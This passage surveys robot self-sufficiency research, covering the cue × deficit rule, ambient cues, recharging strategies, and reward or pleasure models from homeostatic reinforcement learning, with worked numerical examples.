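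Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* describes dimming the lamps as a "working task which is paid in energy". The energy goes into the shared supply, however, so a robot that has done no work can collect it. When two robots are in the arena, one can charge while the other dims the lamps.

Steels intended the energy supply to be so limited that a single robot could not survive. Each would then have to let the other use the charger, much as two birds take turns keeping their eggs warm. The system he built also ran with one robot, so it did not depend on cooperation. People who did not know how it worked still described two robots as cooperating, although Steels had not programmed them to.

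Rolf Pfeifer, a roboticist in Zürich, also studied how observers interpret simple machines. His 1994 simulated robot was a version of Toda's Fungus Eater, an imaginary miner that lives on fungus. As Wawerla describes it, the robot looked for ore if its energy level was higher than the amount of ore it had collected per unit of time, and otherwise looked for fungus. This rule compares quantities with different units, so measuring the ore in grams instead of kilograms could change what the robot did. Pfeifer was mainly interested in the emotions that observers attributed to the robot. Their descriptions are poor evidence that it had emotions, because the rule is so simple.

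### Two robots and an unequal share of work

A robot in the Brussels arena had to divide its time between the lamps and the charger. McFarland and Bösser had calculated the best division in theory from costs and utilities. Steels found this calculation impossible in practice, because nobody could predict exactly how the batteries would behave or how long a robot would take to reach the charger from a given place.

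He gave each robot a number that determined how strongly the boxes attracted it, and let the robot adjust that number. If its battery was full and energy remained in the station, the robot lowered the number slightly and did less work in the next cycle. If the station ran short while the robot was charging, the robot raised the number. With one robot in the arena, this gradually produced a suitable balance between working and charging.

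Two robots sometimes came to share the work equally, but sometimes one ended up doing twice as much as the other. This imbalance could start when one robot happened to work a little less. The other then found less energy at the station and worked more, so the first found more energy than it needed and reduced its work again. The process had a limit, since the arrangement could continue only if the harder-working robot survived.

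The result is a problem for a theory based on one agent's costs. Both robots followed the same rule, and each responded sensibly to the energy it found, yet their shares of the work could settle at very different levels. The difference came from their shared history, but an observer who inferred their cost functions from their behaviour might conclude that one robot gave much less weight to effort.

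### Behaviour without an action selector

Steels did not give the robots a central program that chose between working and charging. They had six behaviours, which all ran at once:

- moving forward
- backing away after touching an obstacle
- veering away before touching one
- steering towards blue light
- steering towards yellow light
- staying still while charging

Each behaviour added to or subtracted from the speeds of the left and right motors, and the robot moved according to the totals.

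The robots knocked against the boxes without any specific instruction in their program to do so. Yellow light drew a robot forward until it hit the box, the collision made it back away, and the light drew it forward again. This continued until the lamp was too dim to attract the robot, so a brighter lamp received more knocks. The robots parked in a similar way, bumping into the sides of the charging station until they ended up between the discs, usually after one or two tries.

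The robot didn't need a separate decision to leave the charger either. The current flowing into the battery cancelled the robot's forward movement, so it began to move again as the battery filled and the current fell. It also left if the lamps took so much energy that little current reached the robot. In both cases it stopped charging when charging had become less productive, without comparing charging with any other activity.

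Steels presented this design as an alternative to action selection. Obstacle avoidance and approach to the lamp were both active throughout, though an observer might see a robot do one and then the other. In a human example from *Embodied Cognitive Science*, someone watching a friend leave a cafeteria could describe him as avoiding a chair, heading for the exit or going to class. These are the observer's descriptions, and they do not imply that the friend has a separate internal module for each activity.

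This seems to contradict McFarland's idea that activities compete for a final common path. However, Steels made an exception for the choice between blue light (fuel) and yellow light (work). He settled it with two internal variables, which he called motivations. One increased as the battery ran down, strengthening the robot's attraction to blue light. The other increased when the robot needed energy but the station had little available, strengthening its attraction to yellow light.

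The robots' steering therefore depended on both an external sign and an internal need, as McFarland's theory would suggest. Unlike the theory, however, the robots added the attractions of the lamp and the charger together. If a robot had a lamp on one side and the charger on the other, the two attractions could in principle affect its motors equally, and it would drive between them. A rule that follows only the stronger attraction avoids that problem.

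### The cue × deficit rule

McFarland and Spier put such a rule into robots of the Brussels type in 1997. According to Wawerla's 2010 thesis, the robot calculated the strength of each cue, which combines availability and accessibility, from its current sensor readings. It worked if

work cue × work deficit > energy cue × energy deficit,

and went to refuel if the energy side was larger. A work deficit could be, for example, the amount by which the robot's earnings fall short of what its owner expects.

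A robot with a work deficit of 20 and an energy deficit of 30 might sense a lamp box with a cue of 4 and a charger with a cue of 2. Multiplying each deficit by its cue gives 80 for working and 60 for refuelling, so the robot works, although its energy deficit is larger. If it moved closer to the charger and that cue rose to 3, the score for refuelling would rise to 90 and the robot would switch to it.

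The cues also weight the needs, even though the rule appears to contain no weights. If an engineer doubled the sensitivity of the sensor that detects the charger, every energy cue would double and the robot would refuel more readily, just as it would if the weight of energy in its goal function were doubled. The designer therefore has to calibrate the sensors with the robot's real costs in mind.

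### Ambient cues

A robot that cannot see a charger has the same problem as the thirsty animal with no water in sight. Its energy cue is zero, so refuelling scores zero however large its energy deficit. If even a little work is in view, the robot keeps working until its battery is flat and never searches for a charger.

McFarland and Spier gave the robot an "ambient cue", a small positive value that stands for the likelihood that the resource exists somewhere out of sight. Wawerla describes it as the robot's trust in the world. The ambient cue keeps the cue for energy above zero when no charger is in sight, so the score for energy still rises as the battery runs down. Once that score exceeds the score for work, the robot starts looking for a charger.

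The size of the ambient cue determines when the search begins. Suppose a full battery holds 100 units, finding a charger takes 25 and the score for working stays at 40. With an ambient cue of 0.5, the robot stops working at an energy deficit of 80, because 0.5 × 80 equals the score for working. It then has only 20 units left and runs out before it finds the charger. With an ambient cue of 1, it stops at a deficit of 40 and has 60 units left, which is more than enough for the search. With an ambient cue of 4, it stops at a deficit of 10 and gets very little work done.

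Any ambient cue above about 0.53 keeps this robot from running out of energy, but this threshold depends on the amount of work as well as the distance to the charger. If a richer supply of work raised the score for working to 80, a robot with an ambient cue of 1 would leave at a deficit of 80 and again run out of energy. No fixed ambient cue is right for every environment, so the designer has to know roughly how long searches take and how attractive the work will be, or the robot has to learn these things.

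### Opportunism

Opportunism means using a resource because it is nearby, even though another need is greater. For example, a person passing a shop on the way to work may buy milk, even with some left at home, because a separate trip later would take longer.

The cue × deficit rule makes a robot opportunistic without additional instructions. Suppose a robot has a work deficit of 60 and an energy deficit of 30, and is driving towards a lamp box with a cue of 2. Working scores 120. If the robot passes a charger with a cue of 5, refuelling scores 150, so the robot turns aside to refuel and may avoid a long search later.

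Cues also help the robot to persist, because they usually become stronger as it approaches a resource. If the energy cue reaches 10 at the charger and the score for work remains 120, the robot stays until its energy deficit has fallen to 12. The energy cue weakens as the robot drives away, so it does not immediately turn back. The 1976 rule favoured rapid alternation between activities when switching had no cost. When a robot's resources are apart, changes in cue strength can prevent much of this alternation.

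Steels observed that his robots could be opportunistic too. A robot already attracted to the charger might still push against a box it passed on the way. He presented this as an advantage over a robot that makes a plan by logic and then carries it out one action at a time.

Stopping on the way to the charger is risky, though. Suppose a robot with an energy deficit of 85 out of 100 is searching for the charger with an ambient cue of 1, so searching scores 85. It passes a box with a cue of 5 when its work deficit is 20. Working scores 100, so the robot stops to work. At the box, the cue rises to 10. If each unit of work uses one unit of energy, the robot does about ten and a half units of work before it resumes its search, with less than 5 units of energy left.

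The quadratic cost function had the same fault near the lethal boundary. Lewis and Cañamero later described another danger of opportunism, in a robot that needed food and drink. When these were in separate parts of its arena, attempts at opportunism could distract the robot from crossing efficiently between them.

### The basic cycle

Real batteries hold a limited amount of energy, so a working robot has to repeat the same few activities, including returning to the charger. Toda's Fungus Eater had no limit on how much fungus, its fuel, it could store. Wawerla points out that it could therefore have gathered all the fungus first and spent the rest of its life collecting ore.

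McFarland and Spier called this repetition a basic cycle and drew it as a loop in the robot's state space. In the simplest version, the space has one axis for energy and another for money. Working uses energy and earns money for the owner. Searching for fuel uses energy but leaves the money unchanged. Refuelling restores energy and may cost money.

For example, a robot starts with 70 units of energy and no money. Working uses 40 units of energy and earns 6 units of money, and finding the charger uses another 10 units of energy. Refuelling then adds 50 units of energy and costs 2 units of money. The table compares two cycles of this robot with those of a robot that uses 25 units of energy on each search.

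| Stage | Money | Energy if a search costs 10 | Energy if a search costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| After working | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| After searching | 6 | 20 | 5 |
| After refuelling | 4 | 70 | 55 |
| After working again | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| After searching again | 10 | 20 | Flat before it finds the charger |
| After refuelling again | 8 | 70 | – |

When a search uses 10 units of energy, the robot ends each cycle back at 70 units of energy and with 4 more units of money, which is what the owner wants. When a search uses 25, the robot spends 65 units of energy in each cycle and regains only 50. Its state drifts towards the lethal boundary, and the battery goes flat during the second search. The robot then has more money than ever before, so an owner who looked only at its earnings would have no warning.

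*Embodied Cognitive Science* applies a similar test to a robot's day. A self-sufficient robot should not end the day with a deficit, because the next day will usually add another. The test has to cover a whole cycle because even a successful robot has less energy after working than before.

The robot with the longer search could close its loop in two ways. It could charge for longer, taking 65 units at the same price per unit, and make a profit of 3.4 per cycle. Or it could use only 25 units of energy on work and make 1.75. Charging for longer is more profitable but riskier when the search varies in length. The robot that charges for longer begins each search with 30 units, so a single search that uses 35 will stop it. The robot that works less begins with 45 and survives. Closing the loop on average is therefore not enough, and the owner has to weigh extra earnings against the risk of losing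 the robot.

Wawerla objects that McFarland and Spier's cycle omits the robot's journey back to work after refuelling. This can matter even when the journey is short. If returning to work used 5 units of the first robot's energy, it would start its cycles with 70, 65, 60, 55 and 50 units. In the fifth cycle, the battery would go flat just as the robot reached the charger. A model without the return journey would predict that this robot could run indefinitely.

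Wawerla also argues that a basic cycle describes behaviour but does not generate it. It shows whether a robot can keep behaving in the same way, but the robot still needs a rule, such as cue × deficit, to decide when to stop working.

### Choosing when to use a tool, 1996

Spier and McFarland had already tested the *d*·*r*·*k* rule on a simulated agent in 1996. In this simulation, the accessibility of a resource depended on whether the agent used a tool. According to Wawerla, an agent that followed the rule did better than both an agent that never used a tool and one that always used one.

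Either fixed policy, always fetching the tool or never fetching it, could waste time. Suppose that an agent can reduce its food deficit by 1 unit a minute without the tool and by 3 with it, but needs 4 minutes to fetch it. Removing a deficit of 3 takes 3 minutes without the tool and 5 with it, while removing a deficit of 12 takes 12 minutes without it and 8 with it. Fetching the tool saves time only when the deficit is greater than 6, so an agent that takes its deficit into account can do better than either fixed policy.

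Both competing rules in the study determined whether the agent used a tool without taking its circumstances into account. Their worse performance is good evidence that this choice should depend on circumstances, but weak evidence for multiplying the deficit by the other two quantities, because another rule that took circumstances into account might have done just as well.

### Four rival strategies, 1997

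In 1997, Spier and McFarland set a harder test by simulating a robot that needed two resources and varying both its sensing range and how the resources were distributed. Wawerla's thesis describes four alternatives to the cue × deficit rule and their graphed performance.

| Strategy | What the robot does | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Cue × deficit | Pursues the resource with the larger product of cue and deficit | Very good in every environment, but second in one |
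| Nearest resource | Consumes whichever resource is closest | Remarkably good for such a simple rule |
| Largest deficit | Consumes the resource it lacks most, and searches if none is in view | Generally very poor |
| Lowest calculated cost | Consumes the resource that should leave it with the lowest cost | Generally very poor |
| Lowest cost or nearest | Calculates the cost, but takes the nearest resource if the chosen one is out of view | About as good as cue × deficit, and best in one environment |

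The calculation in the last two strategies predicts the robot's deficits after a trip. For resource A, the cost is

The cost of going to A and consuming it is (deficit of A − gain from A + loss of A on the way)² + (deficit of B + loss of B from consuming A + loss of B on the way)².

The calculation for B is the same with the letters swapped. The robot still uses the quadratic cost function, but now applies it to the state it expects to reach and includes the cost of travel.

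Suppose a robot has a deficit of 5 in resource A and 8 in resource B. A meal of either reduces its own deficit by 4 and doesn't affect the other. The robot loses 0.1 units of each resource per step. If A is 10 steps away, going there gives a cost of (5 − 4 + 1)² + (8 + 1)² = 85. If B is 30 steps away, going there gives a cost of (5 + 3)² + (8 − 4 + 3)² = 113. The robot should go to A, although it needs B more. If B were 20 steps away, the two costs would be equal, and if it were any closer, the robot should go to B.

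The version with the fallback used the same calculation and did well, so the version without it probably ran into trouble when the chosen resource was out of view. The robot could then pass by something useful to look for something slightly better. The largest-deficit strategy had the same weakness. The three strategies that did well all favoured nearby resources, which suggests that opportunism mattered more in these environments than an accurate calculation of costs.

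Going to the nearest resource would not always work well. If a robot stood in a large patch of food with water some way off, the nearest-resource strategy would keep it eating until it died of thirst. Cue × deficit avoids this because the score for food falls as the robot eats. If this reasoning is correct, the nearest-resource strategy did best when the robot was likely to come across both resources along the way.

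Cue × deficit lost in only one environment, where 20 resources were not clumped and the robot could sense only a short distance. The lowest-cost strategy with the fallback won there, possibly because the fallback always makes the robot take something it can see. A robot that follows cue × deficit with an ambient cue may leave a visible resource to search for the other kind, and such searches take longer when it cannot see far.

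### What "possibly optimal" claims

The simulations in Spier and McFarland's 1997 paper, *Possibly optimal decision-making under self-sufficiency and autonomy*, make it plausible that a robot can come close to the best achievable performance by comparing two products calculated only from its own deficits and what it can sense. The "possibly" in the title is an important qualification, because the simulations do not prove that no other strategy would do better.

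Cue × deficit beat four rivals, but an untested strategy might do better. To show that the rule was optimal, a researcher would have to calculate the best performance any strategy could achieve in the same environment, or prove that no strategy could improve on the rule. Another strategy did better with the 20 scattered resources, so unless that advantage was due to chance, cue × deficit was not optimal in every environment.

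The best choice also depends on the information the robot has. A planner with a complete map could send a robot directly to a charger behind a wall, while a robot with only short-range sensors might have to search for it. The second robot could do worse and still have chosen well. A fair comparison gives both the same information and judges them by the same cost function.

Spier and McFarland thought that a test of decision-making needed two resources, because one made the problem too simple and more than two would add no insight. Wawerla disagrees on both points. A robot that eats fungus and also collects it for its owner has only one resource, yet it faces a difficult choice about when to leave a shrinking patch for another. In Wawerla's view, the difficulty depends on how many mutually exclusive actions are available.

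The order of visits can also become a problem when there are more than two resources. A robot can visit two sites in only two orders, but eight sites in 40,320. A robot that follows cue × deficit chooses only its next move, so it may travel much further than necessary.

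## Later two-need robots, with and without simulated pleasure, 1998–2026

The cue × deficit rule uses only what a robot lacks and what it can sense at that moment. A robot that follows it does not learn from experience, does not account for the cost of changing activities and cannot prepare for a need it does not yet have. Spier and McFarland turned to learning in *Learning to do without Cognition* (1998), a title that fits McFarland's case against explaining what animals do by explicit goals. Later researchers built learning into agents with several needs by defining reward in terms of the agent's deficits. Others kept the needs and the rule simple but worked out how a robot should look ahead, starting with when to recharge and for how long, the most common decision a working robot has to make.

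### When to stop charging

Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, objected that a robot following the cue × deficit rule only reacts, and so cannot cope with the cost of switching between activities. This is slightly too strong, because a cue that grows as the robot approaches a resource does make it stay there for a while. But how long it stays depends on how its sensors respond, and will suit the length of the journey only if the designer has calibrated them well. Wawerla and Vaughan also found it hard to see how the rule could handle work that loses value with delay, such as rescuing trapped miners.

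Many robots recharge whenever the battery falls below a fixed level, and then fill it completely. In 2007, Wawerla and Vaughan showed that a robot doing a realistic surveying task got more done if this level could adapt, and much more if the robot maximised its rate of energy intake. That method took no account of when the work was done, but their 2008 model does. In the model, a robot travels between one charger and one work site, and earns one unit of reward for each second of work. The reward shrinks by a factor β for every second that passes, so with β = 0.97 each second of delay takes 3% off its value.

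If the robot gains energy at the charger half as fast as it uses energy at work, one more second of charging delays the start of work by a second and provides energy for an extra half-second of work. The robot therefore loses the first second of work and gains one and a half seconds at the end, which is worthwhile as long as the last second of work is worth more than two-thirds of the first. At β = 0.97, the value of work falls to two-thirds after 13.3 seconds, so the robot should charge just long enough to work for 13.3 seconds and make the journey there and back.

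In general, if *k*₁ is the rate of charging divided by the rate at which work uses energy, the best working time *w* is the one for which β raised to the power *w* equals 1/(1 + *k*₁). If *k*₂ is the rate at which travel uses energy, again divided by the rate for work, and *t* is the travel time each way, the best charging time is

(*w* + 2*k*₂*t*) / *k*₁.

With *k*₁ and *k*₂ both 0.5 and a travel time of 30 seconds, the charging time is (13.3 + 30) / 0.5, or 86.6 seconds. The journey accounts for 60 of those seconds. (Wawerla and Vaughan print a travel time of 85 seconds beside this example, but that would give a charging time of 196.6 seconds.) A longer journey requires more charging, but in this one-off task it does not change how long the robot should work once it arrives.

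A robot with a large battery should therefore leave the charger before the battery is full. Wawerla and Vaughan believed that nobody in robotics had stated this explicitly. They tested it in a simulated office, with a robot modelled on one they had built. Its battery would take 84 minutes to fill, the journey took about 85 seconds, and β was 0.9997, which halves the value of work about every 38 minutes. For a task the robot had to do only once, the model predicted a best charging time of 2,873 seconds, or 48 minutes, and the best time in simulation was 2,880 seconds. When the robot could keep returning to the charger, the predicted best was 1,219 seconds and the simulated best was 1,170. Shorter charges are better in the repeated task because the robot does not have to do all its work in one session.

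The close agreement shows that small variations in travel time do not invalidate the calculation. It is weaker evidence about real robots, because the simulation used the model's assumption that a battery charges at a constant rate. Real batteries often charge more slowly as they fill, which would be another reason to leave early.

### When to run flat

The same model determines when a robot should stop working. Because work loses value with time, the robot should either work until it has just enough energy left to reach the charger, or keep working until the battery is flat.

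A robot that runs its battery flat gets some extra work done now but gives up all the work it would have done later. In the simulated office, the energy needed for the journey back would power about 42 more seconds of work. Wawerla and Vaughan calculated that running flat is the better choice if β is below 0.9979, the value at which work loses half its worth every five and a half minutes. Their simulations gave about the same threshold. In an urgent rescue, a robot might therefore do more good by using up its battery at the site than by leaving to recharge. The same could be true if the journey were very long or used a lot of energy.

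The robot needs to make this calculation only once. With this kind of discounting, it faces the same future at the end of every work session, apart from a constant reduction in value, so if returning to the charger is worthwhile the first time, it is always worthwhile. That would no longer be true if the battery wore out or the work became scarcer.

The model leaves out the price of the robot. An owner whose robot is stranded loses its future work, but may also have to pay to replace or recover it. Including that expense would make it worthwhile to run the battery flat only for more urgent tasks. Wawerla and Vaughan deliberately gave the robot's survival no value of its own, which they saw as a key difference between robots and animals. In McFarland's terms, β belongs to the goal function, and Wawerla and Vaughan suggest that the owner could adjust β to fine-tune the robot's behaviour.

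### Reacting to a forecast

Wawerla and Vaughan's robot is given the rates and distances in advance and treats them as fixed. O'Brien and Arkin's *Adapting to Environmental Dynamics with an Artificial Circadian System* deals with surroundings that change in a roughly predictable way, as sunlight does over a day. Their agent records past values of a quantity that affects it, such as light, separates the slow trend from the repeating daily pattern, and forecasts the next few hours from both. It does not need a model of why the light changes. It updates the forecast as new measurements come in, much as daylight keeps resetting an animal's internal clock.

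The agent treats the forecast as another sensor reading in its rule for choosing the next activity, and does not make a plan. Each activity gets a score that combines internal need, present conditions and forecast conditions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a solar-powered robot might have a need for energy of 0.4 and present sunlight of 0.6. If it ignores the forecast and weights the two equally, charging scores 0.5. A forecast of a dark afternoon might make this a very good time to charge, with a value of 1. If need still counts for half the score, and present sunlight and the forecast for a quarter each, charging scores 0.6. A robot whose work scored 0.55 would then charge now, but without the forecast it would have kept working.

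This rule adds need and opportunity, whereas McFarland's multiplies them. As with multiplication, an activity still scores zero if its necessary conditions are absent, however great the need. Each activity also has a minimum duration, to stop the robot from repeatedly leaving the charger and coming back.

O'Brien and Arkin tested the system on a simulated solar-powered agent that monitored pests on a farm, and found that forecasts improved both its work and its use of energy. The design partly resolves the objection about looking ahead, since an agent can prepare for a predictable shortage without comparing long sequences of actions. It is less effective at handling the cost of switching, because a fixed minimum duration prevents the worst dithering but the right duration depends on the distance between the sites.

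### Learning from "hedonic value"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number that indicates how well each action turned out, and the designer usually fixes it in advance, for example at +1 for reaching a target. Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013), in *Hedonic Value*, thought a fixed reward too rigid for an agent with several needs. Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, so they made the reward depend on the agent's internal state.

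Their simulated agent had three internal variables: nutrition, stamina and restlessness. It could eat, rest in a shelter or interact with an object, and each activity served one need. The agent wandered until it met an object, then chose what to do with it. One part of its program, the actor, stored a preference for each activity in each state. Another part, the critic, predicted the reward to come. When an activity turned out better than the critic predicted, the program strengthened the preference for it. The agent made one choice in five at random so that it kept exploring.

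The reward for an activity was larger if it reduced the agent's deficits by more, if it left the agent closer to its ideal state, and if useful objects were rare in that environment. At any moment, relieving the larger of two deficits brought more reward, as it would under a quadratic cost. But the effect of being close to the ideal state is odd in a model of pleasure, because it makes the last mouthful the most rewarding. In Cabanac's experiments and in Cos and colleagues' own description of hunger, pleasure fades as a person fills up. In the model, with a single need and before any adjustment for rarity, reducing a deficit from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a reward of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, while reducing it from 0.3 to 0.2 gives 0.1/0.2, or 0.5.

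The simulation ran 20 times in each of three environments. In the ideal one, every object allowed every activity. In the abundant one, half the objects were edible, half could serve as shelter and all allowed interaction. The agent met an object every three or four steps. In the scarce one, each object allowed only one activity and the agent met one about every ten steps. After learning, the agent took an average of 11 activities to get from severe need to a satisfied state in the ideal environment, 18 in the abundant one and 26 in the scarce one.

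The agent also chose activities differently across the environments. In the ideal environment, its choice eventually matched its greatest need 72% of the time, up from about 20% at the start. In the abundant environment, the figure was about 65%. In the scarce environment, the agent mostly did whatever the object in front of it allowed. Activities there brought on average only 54% of the relief of a successful one, compared with 88% in the abundant environment, but the agent kept its average deficits about equally low in both.

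The result suggests that opportunism does not have to be built into an agent, because a learning agent can acquire as much of it as its environment rewards. Cos and colleagues also argued that their state-dependent reward makes adaptation faster than a fixed reward would, but they report no fixed-reward agent for comparison, so the experiment does not support that claim. The adjustment for rarity cannot explain the change of strategy, because it multiplied every reward in a given environment by the same number, which may alter the speed of learning but not the best strategy. The strategy more likely changed because an object in the scarce environment allowed only one useful activity, so an agent that acted only on its greatest need would often have wasted the encounter.

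Cos and colleagues call hedonic value subjective, meaning that it depends on the agent's own condition. They make claims about learning and stability, and do not argue that the simulated agent has feelings.

### A robot with a pleasure hormone

Lewis and Cañamero put simulated pleasure to a different use in a physical robot, a small humanoid called Nao. The pleasure changed how strongly the sight of food or drink affected the robot's choices. It was not a reward, and the robot did not learn.

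The robot lived in an arena two metres square. Red balls were food and green balls were drink, and the robot consumed them by reaching out a hand. It had an energy deficit and a water deficit, each of which rose by 0.4 a second. If either reached 100, the robot counted as dead and the run ended. A robot that started with deficits of 20 and found nothing would last 3 minutes and 20 seconds. In the first two experiments, each bite reduced the relevant deficit by 10.

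The robot acted on whichever motivation was stronger, hunger or thirst. Each had the strength

deficit + deficit × α × cue,

where the cue was the apparent size of the largest suitable ball in view, and α determined how much that sight mattered. This is a close relative of cue × deficit. The extra deficit at the start means that a motivation does not vanish when the resource is out of sight, so the robot will go looking for it. McFarland and Spier had used an ambient cue for the same purpose.

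A higher α makes the robot stay longer at a resource it can see. Suppose it is eating from a ball with a cue of 5, it can't see any drink, and its water deficit stays at 50. With α at 0.1, its hunger is 1.5 times its energy deficit, so it eats until that deficit falls to 33. With α at 0.35, its hunger is 2.75 times the deficit, so it eats until the deficit falls to 18.

The simulated hormone raised α, which was set to a hundredth of the hormone level. When the robot began to consume something and a deficit started to fall, its program released about 16 units of hormone. The excess over a background level of 10 then halved every 3.3 seconds. In earlier work, Cañamero and Avila-García had used a hormone that signalled trouble, such as a growing deficit or a threat. This one signalled that things were getting better, and it kept the robot doing what it was doing.

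### Constant pleasure and need-linked pleasure

Lewis and Cañamero compared this arrangement with three constant values of α. They describe the constant values as hormone levels that stay the same whatever happens to the robot, such as a drug might produce. The lowest, 0.1, matched the background level in the robot with need-linked pleasure. They made ten runs of up to six minutes with each setting.

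The researchers measured the robot's condition afterwards by its "geometric discomfort", which the robot itself did not calculate. They subtracted each deficit from 100, multiplied the two results, took the square root and subtracted that from 100. Deficits of 20 and 80 give a discomfort of 60, compared with an ordinary average of 50. If either deficit reaches 100, the discomfort is also 100, whatever the other is. As one deficit approaches the lethal boundary, the slope of this measure increases without limit, whereas the slope of a quadratic cost stays finite.

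In the first arena, food and drink were plentiful and easy to see. In the second, a box stood in the middle, with food on one side and drink on the other, so the robot had to keep crossing between them.

| Setting | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, divided arena | Deaths in 10 runs, divided arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant low α (0.1) | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 |
| Constant medium α (0.35) | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 |
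| Constant high α (0.6) | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 |
| α raised by need-linked pleasure | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 |

No robot died in the easy arena, where the highest constant level gave the least discomfort. In the divided arena, that level still gave the least discomfort on average but caused more deaths than the medium one. A robot with a high α kept reducing its smaller deficit because the resource for it was in view, which let the other deficit drift towards the boundary. A robot with a low α moved on before it had eaten or drunk enough to survive the crossing.

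Pleasure linked to need was not the best setting in either arena. There were too few runs to rank it firmly below the medium setting, since two equally good settings would differ by three or more deaths about a third of the time. The comparison with the low setting is more informative because those two robots differed only in the release of the hormone. Five deaths against nine suggests that the release helped, but the difference could be chance. Lewis and Cañamero point out that they had not tuned the hormone for performance.

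They found a clearer difference in the pattern of behaviour. With a constant α, raising it to make the robot more persistent also tended to make the robot more opportunistic. The robot with need-linked pleasure was about as persistent as one with a medium α, but only about as opportunistic as one with a low α. The hormone rose while the robot was eating or drinking, when it was useful to continue, and had usually faded by the time the robot was crossing the arena, when a distraction could be fatal. A designer could therefore set persistence through the amount of hormone released and opportunism through the background level. This is an advantage over a single constant, although the experiment did not show that it helps more robots survive.

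### Pleasure unrelated to need

In a third experiment, Lewis and Cañamero added a pleasure that did not depend on nourishment. The program released another 40 units of hormone whenever the robot consumed one of the two resources, as if that resource tasted good. Both resources still triggered the ordinary release linked to need. They reduced the value of each bite to 7, so the results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They again made ten runs in each condition.

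| Balls in the arena | Extra pleasure from | Discomfort | Deaths in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 food, 4 drink | Neither | 47.4 | 0 |
| 4 food, 4 drink | Drink | 43.4 | 0 |
| 6 food, 2 drink | Neither | 57.6 | 4 |
| 6 food, 2 drink | Drink (scarce) | 50.1 | 1 |
| 6 food, 2 drink | Food (plentiful) | 52.2 | 3 |

Extra pleasure from the scarce drink made the robot drink for longer once it found some, so it began its next long search with a smaller water deficit. An observer might see no difference, because a robot's search time and consumption can stay the same while its whole cycle of deficits moves closer to the lethal boundary or further from it.

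Lewis and Cañamero had not expected extra pleasure from the plentiful food to reduce discomfort as well. They explain that a robot that eats for longer becomes thirstier, and then drinks for longer when it finds water. It consumes more food and water overall, with wider swings between its deficits. Two of the three deaths in that condition were from thirst.

These results do not show that the pleasure has to come from a particular resource. Any extra hormone raises α for a time, and in the easy arena a higher α had already reduced discomfort without being tied to anything the robot did. A robot with a constant, higher α would have been a useful comparison in the third arena, but none was tested there. Fewer robots died when the extra pleasure was linked to the scarce resource, but the difference was only two robots (one death against three).

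Lewis and Cañamero conclude that pleasure can help keep a robot viable even when it is unrelated to need, and that the most useful kind depends on the environment. They define pleasure broadly as "liking", call the hormone an abstract model, and do not claim that the robot feels pleasure. The robot compares the strengths of hunger and thirst, which serve as its proximal currency. The hormone only changes how much the sight of a ball adds to those strengths, so it does not play the role that Cabanac gave to pleasure.

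### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a more general way to derive reward from need, using the same kind of state space as McFarland. The drive is a measure of the distance between the animal's present state and its ideal one. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive, so an outcome that moves the animal away from its ideal state is a punishment.

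For a food deficit *x* and a water deficit *y*, the drive is the *m*th root of *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ. If *n* is 2 and *m* is 1, the drive is Sibly and McFarland's quadratic cost. If both are 2, it is the straight-line distance. The two versions rank states in the same order but give different rewards. Under the quadratic cost, a meal that reduces a food deficit from 6 to 4 gives a reward of 36 − 16 = 20, however thirsty the animal is. Under the straight-line distance, the same meal gives a reward of 2 to an animal with no thirst, but only 1.4 to one with a water deficit of 5.

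Keramati and Gutkin prefer values with *n* greater than *m* and *m* greater than 1, because the theory then reproduces several features of animal behaviour. A larger meal is more rewarding than a small one. The same meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and thirst makes it less rewarding. The animal also avoids risk. With *n* = 4, *m* = 3, a food deficit of 6 and no other deficit, a certain meal of 2 units is worth about 4.5, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth about 4.2 on average. These matches support the theory, but the exponents were chosen to fit the behaviour, so the circularity objection to fitted cost functions applies here too.

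### Why the agent has to discount

An agent can collect the same total of these rewards whether or not it stays close to the ideal state. Suppose it starts with a drive of 8. It can reduce the drive to 4 and then to 0, or let it rise to 12 and then bring it to 0. It receives rewards of 4 and 4 on the first path, and −4 and 12 on the second. Both add up to 8, because whatever the agent loses by moving away it gets back on its return. An agent that simply added up its rewards would be indifferent between the two paths, even if a drive of 12 took it close to death.

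Discounting removes the indifference. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 10%, the first path is worth 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 and the second −4 + 10.8 = 6.8. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, for any discount factor γ below 1, the total discounted reward equals the starting drive minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later drives. The agent cannot change its starting drive, so the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward also keeps that sum lowest.

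They offer this as an explanation of why animals prefer to get rewards sooner, but the argument depends on how they define reward. An agent that minimised the sum of its drives directly, as McFarland's animal minimises its cost over time, would prefer the first path without any discounting. So the proof shows that an animal rewarded by changes in its condition needs to discount, but it doesn't show whether real animals discount for this reason.

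### Acting before the deficit appears

Learning lets the agent act before a need arises, which cue × deficit cannot do because a deficit of zero makes the product zero. Keramati and Gutkin's main example comes from an experiment in which animals were injected with alcohol every day after a distinctive signal. At first the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, which indicates that they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

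In the simulation of this experiment, an agent could respond to the signal by warming itself or doing nothing. Warming itself caused a small temperature deviation before the alcohol took effect but prevented a larger one afterwards. This reduced the total punishment, so the agent learned to do it. Like the animals, it overheated when the alcohol did not come. The theory also predicts that animals can learn deliberate preparations, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold. According to a rival theory, such preparations are only reflexes, so an experiment with a lever like this could help decide between the two theories.

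Mathematically, the drive resembles McFarland's cost function, but it corresponds to his goal function because it is part of the agent and directs what the agent learns. It would match the real cost only if the set points and exponents reflected the actual dangers of the environment. Keramati and Gutkin also allow for error in the animal's estimate, based on taste, of how much a food will reduce its deficits. A very tasty food could make the estimate too high and lead the animal to overeat. Homeostatic reinforcement learning can explain how an animal learns to reach its ideal state, but it takes that state and the weight of each need as given.

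### Homeostatic agents in 2025 and 2026

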